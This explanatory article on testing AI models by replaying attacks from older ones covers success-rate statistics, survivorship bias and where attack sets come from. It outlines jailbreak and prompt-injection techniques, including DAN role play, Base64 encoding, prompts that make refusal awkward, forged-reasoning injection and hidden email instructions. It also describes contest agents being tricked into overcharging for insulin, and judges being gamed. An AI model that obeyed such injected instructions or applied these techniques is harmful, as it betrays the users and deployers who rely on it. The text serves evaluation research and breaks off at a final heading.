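# Testing new AI systems with attacks that worked on older ones

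## What an attack set is and what it can be asked to show

An attack set is a collection of inputs meant to make an AI system break its rules. Developers and outside evaluators use these sets to test mostly large language models, which are programs that answer text with text, and agents, which are language models with tools for reading email, browsing the web or running code. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and to follow some people's instructions over others', and they commonly check that this training holds in a new model by replaying attacks that worked on older ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this as normal practice in research on defences, where evaluators rerun a published set of prompts that each worked against some earlier model when first released. The method takes little effort and gives every model the same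 test, but it only measures how a model handles old attacks, and people who read the score usually want to know how it will handle future ones.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and how evaluators count them

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a harmless example, a model refuses to write homework essays, so the user asks for a play in which a pupil reads one aloud. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions that override the system's proper ones, often in material that an agent reads on a user's behalf. For example, an email that an agent has to summarise might contain a line telling it to reply with the word "banana" instead. A more serious example, from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's account of its tests on a model), is hidden text in an email that tells the agent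 to send out a company's recent internal messages. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to the design of agents, which generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted data in one input.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack works. If 3 of 100 emails get a "banana" out of the agent, the rate is 3%. Counting attempts can give a very different rate from counting cases. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, a rate of 32.5%.

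Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why the success rate over repeated attempts can be much higher than the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and K = 392, the number of samples per prompt in one well-known jailbreak study, that probability is 98%. In a milder case, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI repeated each of five injection tasks 25 times.

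In large tests, another model usually judges whether an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected score is the judge's hit rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the share of attacks that fail. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, checked their automated judges against human labels on 600 responses. The judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and raised a false alarm on 2.3% of the other responses. With those error rates, a system that truly fails 1% of the time would have an expected score of about 3%, most of it false alarms. Such errors affect a bare rate of one or two per cent more than they affect the study's main counts, which include a jailbreak only if it works on more than 75% of the requests in some domain.

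The other distinction is between a fixed set, which testers write in advance and run unchanged on every system, and an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to how the system behaves. Sending the same fifty emails to every agent is a fixed test, while a sender who sees the "banana" line fail and rewrites it as a notice from the IT department is adapting. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines a static benchmark as one where the testers settle the attack strings before the defence goes into use. Timm and colleagues instead count an attack as static even if a language model rewrites it, provided the rewriting model never sees the target's reply. Some tests combine the two approaches. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had trained on earlier models before Anthropic used it against the new ones. Adaptive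 attacks often succeed where fixed ones fail, and Anthropic warns that fixed datasets can give a "false sense of security".

### Where the attacks come from

The attacks in a set can have three origins, and the origin (the set's provenance) affects what the set is likely to lack.

Some attack sets consist of attacks that have already succeeded. The prompt-injection benchmark in the Opus 5 system card came from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a security firm, in which participants tried to make leading models take harmful actions in 28 scenarios. After removing duplicates, the testers kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well, meaning that they also worked on models other than the one they were first found on. Attacks like these are known to have worked on at least one model, but they are a filtered sample, open to survivorship bias, because failed, unreported and not yet invented attacks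 are missing.

Other attacks come from a theory of why models fail, which lets a tester derive attacks nobody has yet used. CAISI's explanation of prompt injection can serve as one such theory. If agents cannot reliably separate instructions from data, then anything an agent reads might contain instructions it will follow, and a tester can try calendar invitations and file names before attackers do. Timm and colleagues mention another such idea, that encoding a request may put it into a form on which the model has had less safety training.

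The remaining source is automated search, in which a program generates many candidates and keeps the ones that work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a shift from attacks that people write by hand to automated search. Some programs use a model's gradients to find a string of characters that defeats its training, and others use one language model to attack another and refine its attempts.

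Real sets mix these sources. Timm and colleagues started from 67 building blocks, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. They adapted the material instead of copying it because they expected developers to have patched the exact texts in wide circulation. A program then drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possibilities, and an experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500 by hand. Observation, judgement and random sampling all went into the result, but it is still a fixed set, because whether a set is fixed doesn't depend on where its attacks came from. Even the output of a sophisticated search becomes a fixed set once somebody saves it and replays it later.

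### Four claims that a test might support

People use scores on attack sets to argue for at least four claims: that known vulnerabilities are still fixed, that one model is more robust than another, that no serious attack exists, and that attackers will breach a system at a given rate. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A fixed set of attacks works very well for checking known holes. Software engineers similarly re-run old bug reports against each new release. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that safety training appears to have largely closed the well-documented holes, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces. The check is still worth repeating because progress is uneven. When Timm and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's Grok, the ten biology jailbreaks that their expert had found on Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok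 4.5, but results in the other four domains were as bad or worse. They say that a model that fails their minimum standard lacks state-of-the-art security, but that a model that passes may still be insecure.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two models' scores is sound only if the quantities behind the scores are worth comparing and each score is a valid measurement of its quantity. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models faced identical attacks, the tenfold gap is decent evidence of how they compare on those attacks. Extra safeguards cannot explain Opus 5's lower rate, since Anthropic tested its own models without them, while the rivals' public versions may have had some. But Anthropic marks the result for Google's Gemini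 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable, because that model had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. A model tends to look weak against attacks that people developed on it.

Even a clean comparison can mislead readers about why two models differ. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models, an automated tree search succeeded 8.75% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against the older Fable 5. Fable 5 also declined to answer far more of the adversarial prompts. Among the prompts each model answered, the rates were 12.1% and 9.7%, so much of the older model's advantage came from refusing more often. With persuasion-based prompts, the gap remained after refusals were excluded. Someone who only cares how many attacks get through can use the rates that include refusals, since a refused attack has failed.

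An attack set cannot establish that no serious attack exists, however many of its attacks fail. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", in which a single success shows that an attack exists. Careful developers word their findings to reflect this limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states only that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Press coverage can be less careful. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on zero successes across 129 browser scenarios, though the article also mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent will meet, which they were not, zero successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding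 in up to 2.3% of cases. Timm and colleagues interpret their own null results more carefully. They found no jailbreak that worked across a whole domain for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and used that result to set a lower bound on the cost of finding one by their method.

The remaining claim, about frequency, is the one a company deploying an agent most needs. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's performance on the items in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar items. The two can differ, and the second is more uncertain. The problem is harder for attacks, because the attacks a system will meet may not be similar to the benchmark items at all.

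### The breach-rate formula

Sort attacks by technique, meaning the underlying method, which many differently worded attacks can share. For each technique, let q be the share of real attacks that use it and s the share of those attacks that succeed on the new system. The real breach rate R, the share of all real attacks that succeed, is the sum of the products:

R = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₙsₙ

Running an attack set gives estimates of the s values, at least for the wordings in the set, but no information about q. The average uses the set's own mix of techniques in place of q, and any technique missing from the set gets a weight of zero.

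Suppose an attack set contains equal numbers of attacks using two techniques, A and B. On the new system, A works 1% of the time and B 2%, so the tester reports a 1.5% success rate. Suppose also that a tenth of real attacks use a technique C, which the set lacks and which works 40% of the time, and that the rest are split equally between A and B.

| Technique | Success on the new system | Share of the set | Share of real attacks | Adds to the test score | Adds to the real rate |
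|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 50% | 45% | 0.50 points | 0.45 points |
| B | 2% | 50% | 45% | 1.00 points | 0.90 points |
| C | 40% | 0% | 10% | 0 | 4.00 points |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 1.5% | 5.35% |

The real rate of 5.35% is more than three times the reported 1.5%, and three quarters of the breaches come from C, a technique the tester never tried. Running A and B ten thousand more times would narrow the error bar around 1.5% without moving the estimate closer to 5.35%. NIST's wider intervals would not help much either, because they allow for unseen items similar to those in the set, and C is not similar to them.

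The harm from a gap in the set is proportional to q times s. If only one attack in a hundred used C, the real rate would be about 1.9%, and few people would mind the error. A gap can also rank systems wrongly. A rival system that does worse on the same set, at 3%, but fails against C only 5% of the time has a real rate of 3.2% and is the safer choice.

The weights can be wrong even when no technique is missing. Timm and colleagues spread both of their pools roughly evenly over 23 core strategies, which is sensible for testing breadth, but nobody expects attackers to use all 23 equally often. The formula also leaves out how severe a breach is. CAISI's five injection tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to copying a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom, yet each success counts equally toward the 57% average.

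### Why the corrected average is still too low

Suppose the tester learns about C, adds it to the set with the right weight, and reports 5.35%. That figure assumes q is fixed, but attackers choose their techniques and prefer what works. If half of them move to C while the others stay divided between A and B, the rate rises to 20.75%. If all of them move, it is 40%. Attackers tend to move towards the technique with the highest s, and an average over last year's attacks lags behind that shift. This is why Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence should be judged by how it stands up to the strongest possible attacker. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success further, since five independent tries with C succeed at least once 92% of the time.

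Timm and colleagues' two pools illustrate how much selection can matter, since both use the same building blocks and differ mainly in how the combinations were chosen. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations (about 6%) worked across at least one whole domain, compared with 385 of the expert's 500 (77%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert had mostly concentrated on a few effective building blocks and left out the ineffective ones, without tailoring anything to a particular model. The exact ratio means little because only one person made the selection, but real attackers can make the same kind of choice.

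Attackers do not always know which technique is best, though. Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts. Real attackers usually cannot see the system they are targeting and risk detection with each attempt. The real rate in the example should therefore fall between 5.35% and 40% per attempt, depending on how quickly attackers learn about C and how much it costs to find. For some models, that cost is not a great obstacle. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a jailbreak that works across a whole domain, by random search with their toolkit, costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

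## Collecting attacks that have worked, and what the record leaves out

The quickest way to build an attack set is to collect attacks that have already worked. Forums and prompt-sharing websites are open to any tester, but they hold only what their users chose to post. A developer's user logs also include failed attempts, but the developer learns of a success only when a filter or reviewer flags it, and outsiders rarely see the logs. Incident reports describe attacks that did real damage, but they are few and often omit the text a tester would need to replay the attack. Public competitions pay people to attack a system, and the organisers record every attempt.

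Wherever the attacks come from, the tester must then confirm that they work, remove copies, draw a sample small enough to run, and label it. Each step changes what the finished set measures.

### "Do Anything Now", 2023

Users began trading prompts that got around ChatGPT's refusals almost as soon as OpenAI released it in November 2022. The most famous asked the model to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character with no rules. In one version, the character began with ten tokens and lost five each time it refused a question. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from the year up to December 2023. They drew on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets, and counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

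Shen and colleagues generally counted a prompt as a jailbreak if its author had tagged it as one, or if it appeared in a forum or on a website devoted to jailbreaks. Three people then labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly. Their agreement shows that people can recognise an attempted jailbreak, but not whether the attempt works. Most contributors were amateurs, and the comments under their posts often discussed whether the prompt was any good.

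To find copies, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They found 131 groups of similar prompts, about 91% of which had fewer than nine members. Edit distance is good at finding prompts that were copied and slightly changed, but it is poor at grouping prompts by technique. A French translation of the DAN prompt, for example, would be put in a new group even though it uses the same trick.

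They tested the prompts for success only after this. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 forbidden questions and asked each combination five times. On GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks had an average success rate of 68.5%, but the model also answered 41.0% of the questions when asked directly, with no jailbreak. For questions about political lobbying, it answered 96.7% of the time when asked directly and 89.6% with the jailbreaks. For illegal activities, the jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%. Without the direct questions as a control, a tester would have credited the jailbreaks with many answers that the model would have given without them.

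The 55 prompts did about as well on OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one, but on the 6 November version their average success rate fell to 10.3%. Questions asked without a jailbreak still got answers 41.6% of the time, so adding an old jailbreak now made an answer less likely. The model even refused to say what 1 + 1 makes when the question came inside one of the prompts that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks, and it seems to have depended heavily on the prompts' exact wording. When they put typos into 10% of the words, the success rate of the best prompt rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Testing the November model on the unaltered collection would therefore mostly have measured how well OpenAI had blocked known prompts.

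Labelling attacks by technique takes more judgement than tagging them as jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website that Shen and colleagues also used. Three of them independently sorted the prompts into eight patterns from an earlier report. They then met to settle their disagreements, revised the patterns and sorted again, ending with ten patterns. A prompt could have several labels. About 97% of the prompts involved pretence, such as role play, while 6% tried to shift the model's attention to a different task, such as translating or continuing a text.

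### The Agent Red Teaming competition, 2025

A competition gives the tester much more control. Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 anonymised models in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, an agent acting as a medical clerk had access to the records of 100 patients, and the participant had to make it reveal someone else's. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%. It was 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 27.1% for instructions planted in material that the agent read.

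There were too many successes, 62,000, to confirm by hand. In some settings a short program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, in others three language models voted on whether the attack had worked, and some used both. Participants soon found ways to satisfy these judges without doing the task. One participant, who had to make an agent speak French against its instructions, asked it to repeat "week-end" a hundred times. Another, who had to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, persuaded it that the vials were ten times stronger than usual. The insulin attack broke the contest's rules because the agent did not know that it was doing wrong, but a patient would still have paid ten times the legal price.

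With this many failures, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false successes. At the 2.3% rate of the judges in FAR.AI's study, 1.74 million failed attempts would produce about 40,000 false successes, roughly two thirds of the number of successes the contest recorded. The contest used different judges, so this is not an estimate of its false successes, but it does explain why the organisers had a stricter model judge the successes again, with instructions to give the lower score in uncertain cases. Those instructions remove false successes but also discard some real ones.

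They sampled up to five of the remaining attacks for each combination of setting and model, which produced the 4,700 attacks of the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. The maximum for 44 settings and 22 models is 4,840, so almost every combination supplied its full five. The cap stops the models that were easiest to attack from dominating the set. It also removes most of the information about how often people used each technique, so the mix of attacks in the benchmark cannot be used as q, the shares of real attacks in the breach-rate formula.

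The benchmark's best-known result is that most models broke their rules in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 attacks. But each setting has about 107 attacks, and for a model that took part in the contest, up to five of these had already beaten it in that same setting. Near-total failure after 100 tries is therefore close to guaranteed for these models. The attacks also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which are a fairer test because they had not taken part.

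### Why observed attacks are worth having

Ordinary people can carry out the attacks that have been observed. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once, and nothing suggests that they needed special equipment or access to a model's internals. The 2025 contest paid out $171,800, or less than ten cents per attempt and under three dollars per success. Professional attackers might charge more, but these figures are good evidence that the attacks are practical outside the laboratory.

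People also think of things that no search was set up to find. A program that hunts for useful strings of characters would not invent a character who loses tokens for refusing, or a new strength of insulin. Shen and colleagues point out that automated methods often start from jailbreaks that users wrote, so even a tester who prefers search depends partly on this material. And a good idea travels. One contest attack had a blank into which the attacker could drop any harmful request, and it worked in 58% of the settings tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash. (The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports this as success 58% of the time, but the figure counts settings, not attempts.)

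Attacks described as "observed" come from very different situations, though. An attack from a fraud investigation shows what a real criminal wanted, and that the method was worth the trouble and risk. A prize contest shows what people can do when the organisers choose the targets, give instant feedback and invite them to keep trying. Contestants have no reason to hide and lose nothing by failing, so their successes are good evidence that an attack is possible but poor evidence of how often anyone will use it or for what purpose. The "Do Anything Now" collection falls between these two, since posting a jailbreak on a hobby forum is neither a crime nor a contest entry. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the forbidden questions, so their success rates do not describe what the forum's users were actually asking. A set that mixes attacks of different origins should label each attack with its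 origin.

### Abraham Wald and the missing aircraft

All these collections are open to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that passed a filter. The usual illustration is the mathematician Abraham Wald's work on American aircraft losses in the Second World War. In the popular story, officers want to armour the places where returning bombers have the most bullet holes, and Wald tells them to armour the places with the fewest, because planes hit there did not come back. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* found very little evidence for the dramatic parts. Wald's memoranda are dry and technical, and contain no recommendations for the military. But Casselman also quotes a recollection that supports the core of the story. Wald's wartime colleague W. Allen Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald devised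 a way to estimate how vulnerable each part really was.

The method itself is more instructive than the legend. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a posthumous reprint of the memoranda, works through an invented mission of 400 planes. Of these, 240 return unhit, 119 return with between one and four hits, and 41 are lost. Suppose that a plane survives each hit with the same probability h, whatever hits it has already taken. If a share aⱼ of all the planes came back with j hits, then a share aⱼ/hʲ must have received j hits in the first place. Assuming that only hits bring planes down, and that no plane took more than four, these shares have to add up to the share of planes that were hit at all:

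a₁/h + a₂/h² + a₃/h³ + a₄/h⁴ = 1 − a₀

With Wald's numbers, h = 0.85, so an average hit has a 15% chance of bringing down a plane. To get the chance that a plane survives a hit to a particular part, Wald divides that part's share of the hits on returning planes by its share of the plane's surface, then multiplies by 0.85.

| Part | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that a hit downs the plane |
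|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

The engines show few holes for their size because many planes hit there were lost. But to do the calculation, Wald also had to know how many planes set out and how the enemy's fire was spread over them, and neither could be learned from the returning planes. In this example he assumed that each part was hit in proportion to its area, and he suggested the military could check the spread by firing dummy bullets. The problem has no solution if the spread is unknown. Wald notes that if every hole on the returning planes is in one area, then either the other area was never hit or every hit there was fatal.

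A list of successful attacks is ambiguous in the same way. Only 6% of Liu and colleagues' prompts tried to shift the model's attention, which could mean that the technique rarely works or that few people had tried it. A tester needs to know how many attempts used each technique. Forums can't provide that number, but a contest can if the organisers sort the failures by technique as well as the successes. FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations are the closest equivalent to Wald's dummy bullets, because the researchers knew how they had distributed their attempts across the techniques in the toolkit.

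The comparison fails in other ways. Wald's missing planes had all suffered the damage he was studying, whereas most missing attacks failed and nobody kept them. Leaving them out makes the typical attack look stronger than it is. Attacks that worked so quietly that nobody reported them are more like the lost bombers, and leaving those out makes the system look safer than it is. One set can therefore have both biases. Wald could also list and measure the parts of a plane, while nobody has a complete list of attack techniques. Finally, attackers look for whatever works and do more of it, whereas the gunfire in Wald's case did not adapt to hit the engines more often.

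Wald also warned that anyone predicting losses in later combats would have to study whatever changes from one combat to the next, such as the angle of attack or the enemy's guns. When testers use old attacks on a new AI system, the target has changed too.

### How attacks go missing

Failed attacks are the largest omission from the record. The contest produced about 1.74 million unsuccessful attempts, none of which could enter the benchmark, and people don't post most of their failures on forums. This matters because an attack that failed against one model on one day may still work against another model or at another time.

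Some successful attacks never become public. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to spread their prompts to open platforms, to avoid detection. One group of jailbreaks took 109 days to travel from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Prompts that spread little can still work well. In a random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups, the average success rate was 64.4%, slightly below the 68.5% for the large groups. Sixteen of the sampled prompts worked more than 95% of the time, and half of those came from Discord. Shen and colleagues found the six Discord servers they studied among the 20 with the most members in a search for "ChatGPT", so they were unlikely to see smaller and more secretive groups of users.

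Attackers also tend to choose targets that are easy to break. On FlowGPT, a website that asks contributors to name the model they are targeting, 90% of jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's popularity may explain this more than its weakness. Jailbreaks worked equally often on both models in Shen and colleagues' tests, though Liu and colleagues found GPT-4 better protected. According to Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, the ten people with the most successful breaks in the contest could get fast-tracked job interviews, which rewards reusing a successful attack on whichever agents it works on. Prizes for being first to break a model created the opposite incentive.

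A few enthusiasts can strongly influence what a collection contains. In the 2023 data, 28 accounts, or 3.5% of the contributors, kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They shared an average of nine prompts each, around 250 in total, which is more than a sixth of the collection. The busiest account shared 36. If these people happened to like role play and dislike foreign languages, the collection will contain more role play and fewer foreign-language prompts as a result.

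A set that keeps every successful attack over-represents weak models. Suppose two models face equal numbers of attacks, and 6% succeed against one and 1.5% against the other. Four fifths of the successes will come from the weaker model. How much this matters depends on how well attacks transfer between models, which the ART researchers measured by trying attacks found on one model against the others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models generally also worked on the less robust ones, which were vulnerable to attacks found on almost any model. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to share weaknesses.

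A set made up mainly of attacks that worked on weak models will probably make a strong new system look more robust than it is. A tester who can run only a few hundred attacks should favour those that beat the most robust models available or the same developer's previous model. A more capable new system still needs testing, because across the models in the study, robustness had little consistent relation to capability and almost none to release date.

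### Selection by luck

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. If somebody tries 1,000 different attacks once each, and each works 10% of the time, about 100 will succeed and enter the set. If they run those 100 again on the same model, only about 10 will work. The success rate drops, even though the attacks and the model are the same, because the set includes only attacks that happened to work on the first try.

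Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 attacks always work and the other 900 never do. The first round still has 100 successes in 1,000 tries, but all 100 work again when retried. Distinguishing the two cases takes a second trial, because the original record is the same in both.

A tester can mistake luck for progress. If the 100 attacks that succeeded by luck are run on a new model that is exactly as weak as the old one, the success rate appears to fall from 100% to 10%, and the developer may announce that it has fixed nine attacks in ten. Testers can avoid this by rerunning the set on the old model at the same time and comparing the two models' rates. Neither rate should include the successes that got the attacks into the set.

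Luck cannot explain why most of the attacks in the ART benchmark worked in the contest. When tested again, they succeeded on the first try in 20% to 60% of settings, compared with 3.4% of all attempts in the contest. If they had just been lucky, their success rate would have dropped back to about 3.4%. They were clearly much stronger than the average submission, though many still failed on any given try.

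### Keeping a better record

The obvious precaution is to repeat each attack several times before adding it to the collection. If an attack must work in at least three of five new trials, fewer than one of the 100 lucky attacks above would pass on average, while an attack that works 80% of the time would pass 94% of the time. But a strict rule discards useful information. Someone who makes 22 independent attempts with an attack that works 10% of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success, and an automated attacker can easily make that many. It is better to keep such an attack and record its estimated success rate than to label it a success or a failure.

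Repetition has limits. The ART researchers ran their tests, where they could, at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Repeated trials at that setting largely reproduce the first answer, so they reveal little about how well the attack would work at the settings real users have. Repetition also doesn't correct a bad judge. If the agent says "week-end" in a hundred trials, the same judge will make the same mistake each time, and only a better judge or a human reader will catch it.

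Every entry should also record the exact version of its source model and the date. A prompt that beat GPT-3.5 in March 2023 meant something different after November of that year. Dates matter even within a single contest. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition after participants had practised for weeks, and the organisers caution that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Dates also let a tester rebuild the set as it stood at an earlier time, which is necessary for a fair check of its predictions.

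The record should also include the number of attempts behind each success and a sample of the failures. Replaying a random 5,000 of the 1.74 million failures would be enough to show whether attacks that used to fail have begun to work, and would cost about as much as running the benchmark. If 1% of that sample succeeded against a new model, the full set of failures would contain about 17,000 working attacks, more than three times the number in the benchmark.

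## Generating attacks from theory or by automated search

Testers can create new attacks by reasoning about why models fail or by running a program that tries many candidates.

### *Jailbroken*, 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two causes and used both to design new ones.

One cause of successful attacks is known as competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes safety conflict with the other two. For example, a user can ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless. Text that opens this way rarely turns into a refusal, so the model tends to go on to answer the question.

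The other cause is mismatched generalisation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a collection that covers far more than its safety training does, so it may understand a request in a form that it never learnt to refuse. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way to write any data as ordinary characters. GPT-4 could follow instructions written in Base64, but its safety training probably included none.

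A tester can use each cause to invent attacks. For competing objectives, the tester looks for innocent instructions that make refusing awkward, such as a ban on words usually found in refusals. For mismatched generalisation, the tester lists the forms a model can read or write and tries those that safety training is likely to have missed. The tester has to guess which ones it missed because developers rarely publish their safety data, and Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly.

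The researchers compared their attacks with control versions. Replacing the cheerful opening with a plain "Hello!" cut the success rate on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%, and reversing the rules about banned words cut it from 25% to zero. Encoding both the request and the answer in Base64 worked 34% of the time, compared with 9% for encoding only the request and 6% for encoding only the answer. The controls are about as long and odd as the real attacks, so the feature the theory picks out in each attack seems to matter.

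Wei and colleagues then compared their attacks with four popular ones from JailbreakChat, which they chose using the site's votes and scores. They used 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, and labelled the answers by hand.

| Attack | Origin | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest combination on GPT-4 | Theory | 94% | 81% |
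| Base64 | Theory | 34% | 38% |
| Banned refusal words | Theory | 25% | 16% |
| Cheerful opening | Theory | 22% | 0% |
| Best web jailbreak | JailbreakChat | 75% | 0% |
| Request with no attack | Control | 3% | 0% |

On GPT-4, the best web jailbreak beat every attack derived from the theory except the strongest, which combined six ideas and led by a modest margin. The combination worked on 30 of the 32 requests and on 93% of a further 317, compared with 24 and 86% for the web jailbreak.

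The difference was far larger on Claude. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, the basis of the popular web jailbreaks. Claude refused even a harmless request placed in one of these role plays. A tester who replayed only the best web jailbreak would have found Claude immune, but in the full test, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests. Wei and colleagues had used theory to devise attacks that Anthropic had not yet trained Claude to resist.

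The comparison between theory and observation was uneven, though. Wei and colleagues tested more than twenty attacks of their own but only four jailbreaks from the web, and versions of several of their own attacks were already circulating online. The strongest combination also depended partly on the skill of the people who assembled it, and another team with the same theory might have done worse.

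### How the theory has fared

Like other attacks, the individual attacks from 2023 have become less effective against newer models, as the red-team study of Anthropic's models found for encoding and splitting requests. This fits mismatched generalisation, which implies that such an attack stops working once safety training covers it. Looking for gaps in safety training may remain useful even after the gaps it first found are closed.

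There is still little evidence for the explanation itself. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, interpret a test of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as support for mismatched generalisation. They asked for harmful material inside a table contrasting good and bad answers, and succeeded 14.3% of the time. When they also asked the model to rate its confidence, the success rate rose to 71.4%. They conclude that the model had learnt to resist each trick separately but not the two together.

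The test is small, since these percentages correspond to one and five of seven categories of harm, with ten prompts in each. It also cannot separate the two causes, because the table presents harmful text as educational material, and Shida and colleagues list an educational pretext as an example of competing objectives. The theory has this weakness in general, since someone who already knows that a jailbreak works can usually describe it as a case of one cause or the other. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis, but adds that why safeguards fail is still not understood well enough.

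In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell offer a newer and more testable theory of prompt injection. They argue that models partly judge who wrote a text by how it sounds. Developers label text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, but a model can mistake text that sounds like its reasoning for the real thing, even when the label says otherwise. To measure this confusion, they built a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, and then tried 626 attacks containing forged reasoning. The attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest confusion and 90% of the time in the group with the highest.

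Some of that range comes from the design, because the 626 attacks included versions that the researchers had rewritten in a plainer style. Even so, a tester with a probe can rank attacks before running them and then check whether the ranking was right, which nobody can do with competing objectives. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

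### Search as a loop

Automated search doesn't require a theory of why a model fails. A program proposes an attack, tests it on the target model, scores the result and revises the attack, repeating until it succeeds or runs out of tries. Search methods differ mainly in how they revise the attack.

Some automated searches use gradients, which show how each small change to the input would alter the chance of a forbidden answer. The program swaps characters or word fragments to raise that chance, often producing a string that looks like gibberish. This method usually needs the target's internal weights, and it does not suit agents well, because the program cannot compute a gradient through a step where the agent calls an outside tool.

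Other programs have a language model do the revising. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), one of the most common, an attacker model writes several variants of a prompt and a judge model scores the replies. The program drops the weak prompts and has the attacker write new variants of the rest. This works through an ordinary chat window, but the search has to start again for each new task and often takes hundreds of queries.

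A third option is to train a model to write attacks, using reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards the model can write attacks for tasks it has not seen before.

All these methods tend to find the same techniques repeatedly. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, a post that predates the company's current system, describes the usual failures, in which automated attackers either repeat known techniques or produce new ones that don't work. Rewarding a program for each success does not encourage it to search for a second technique once it has found one.

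### GPT-Red, July 2026

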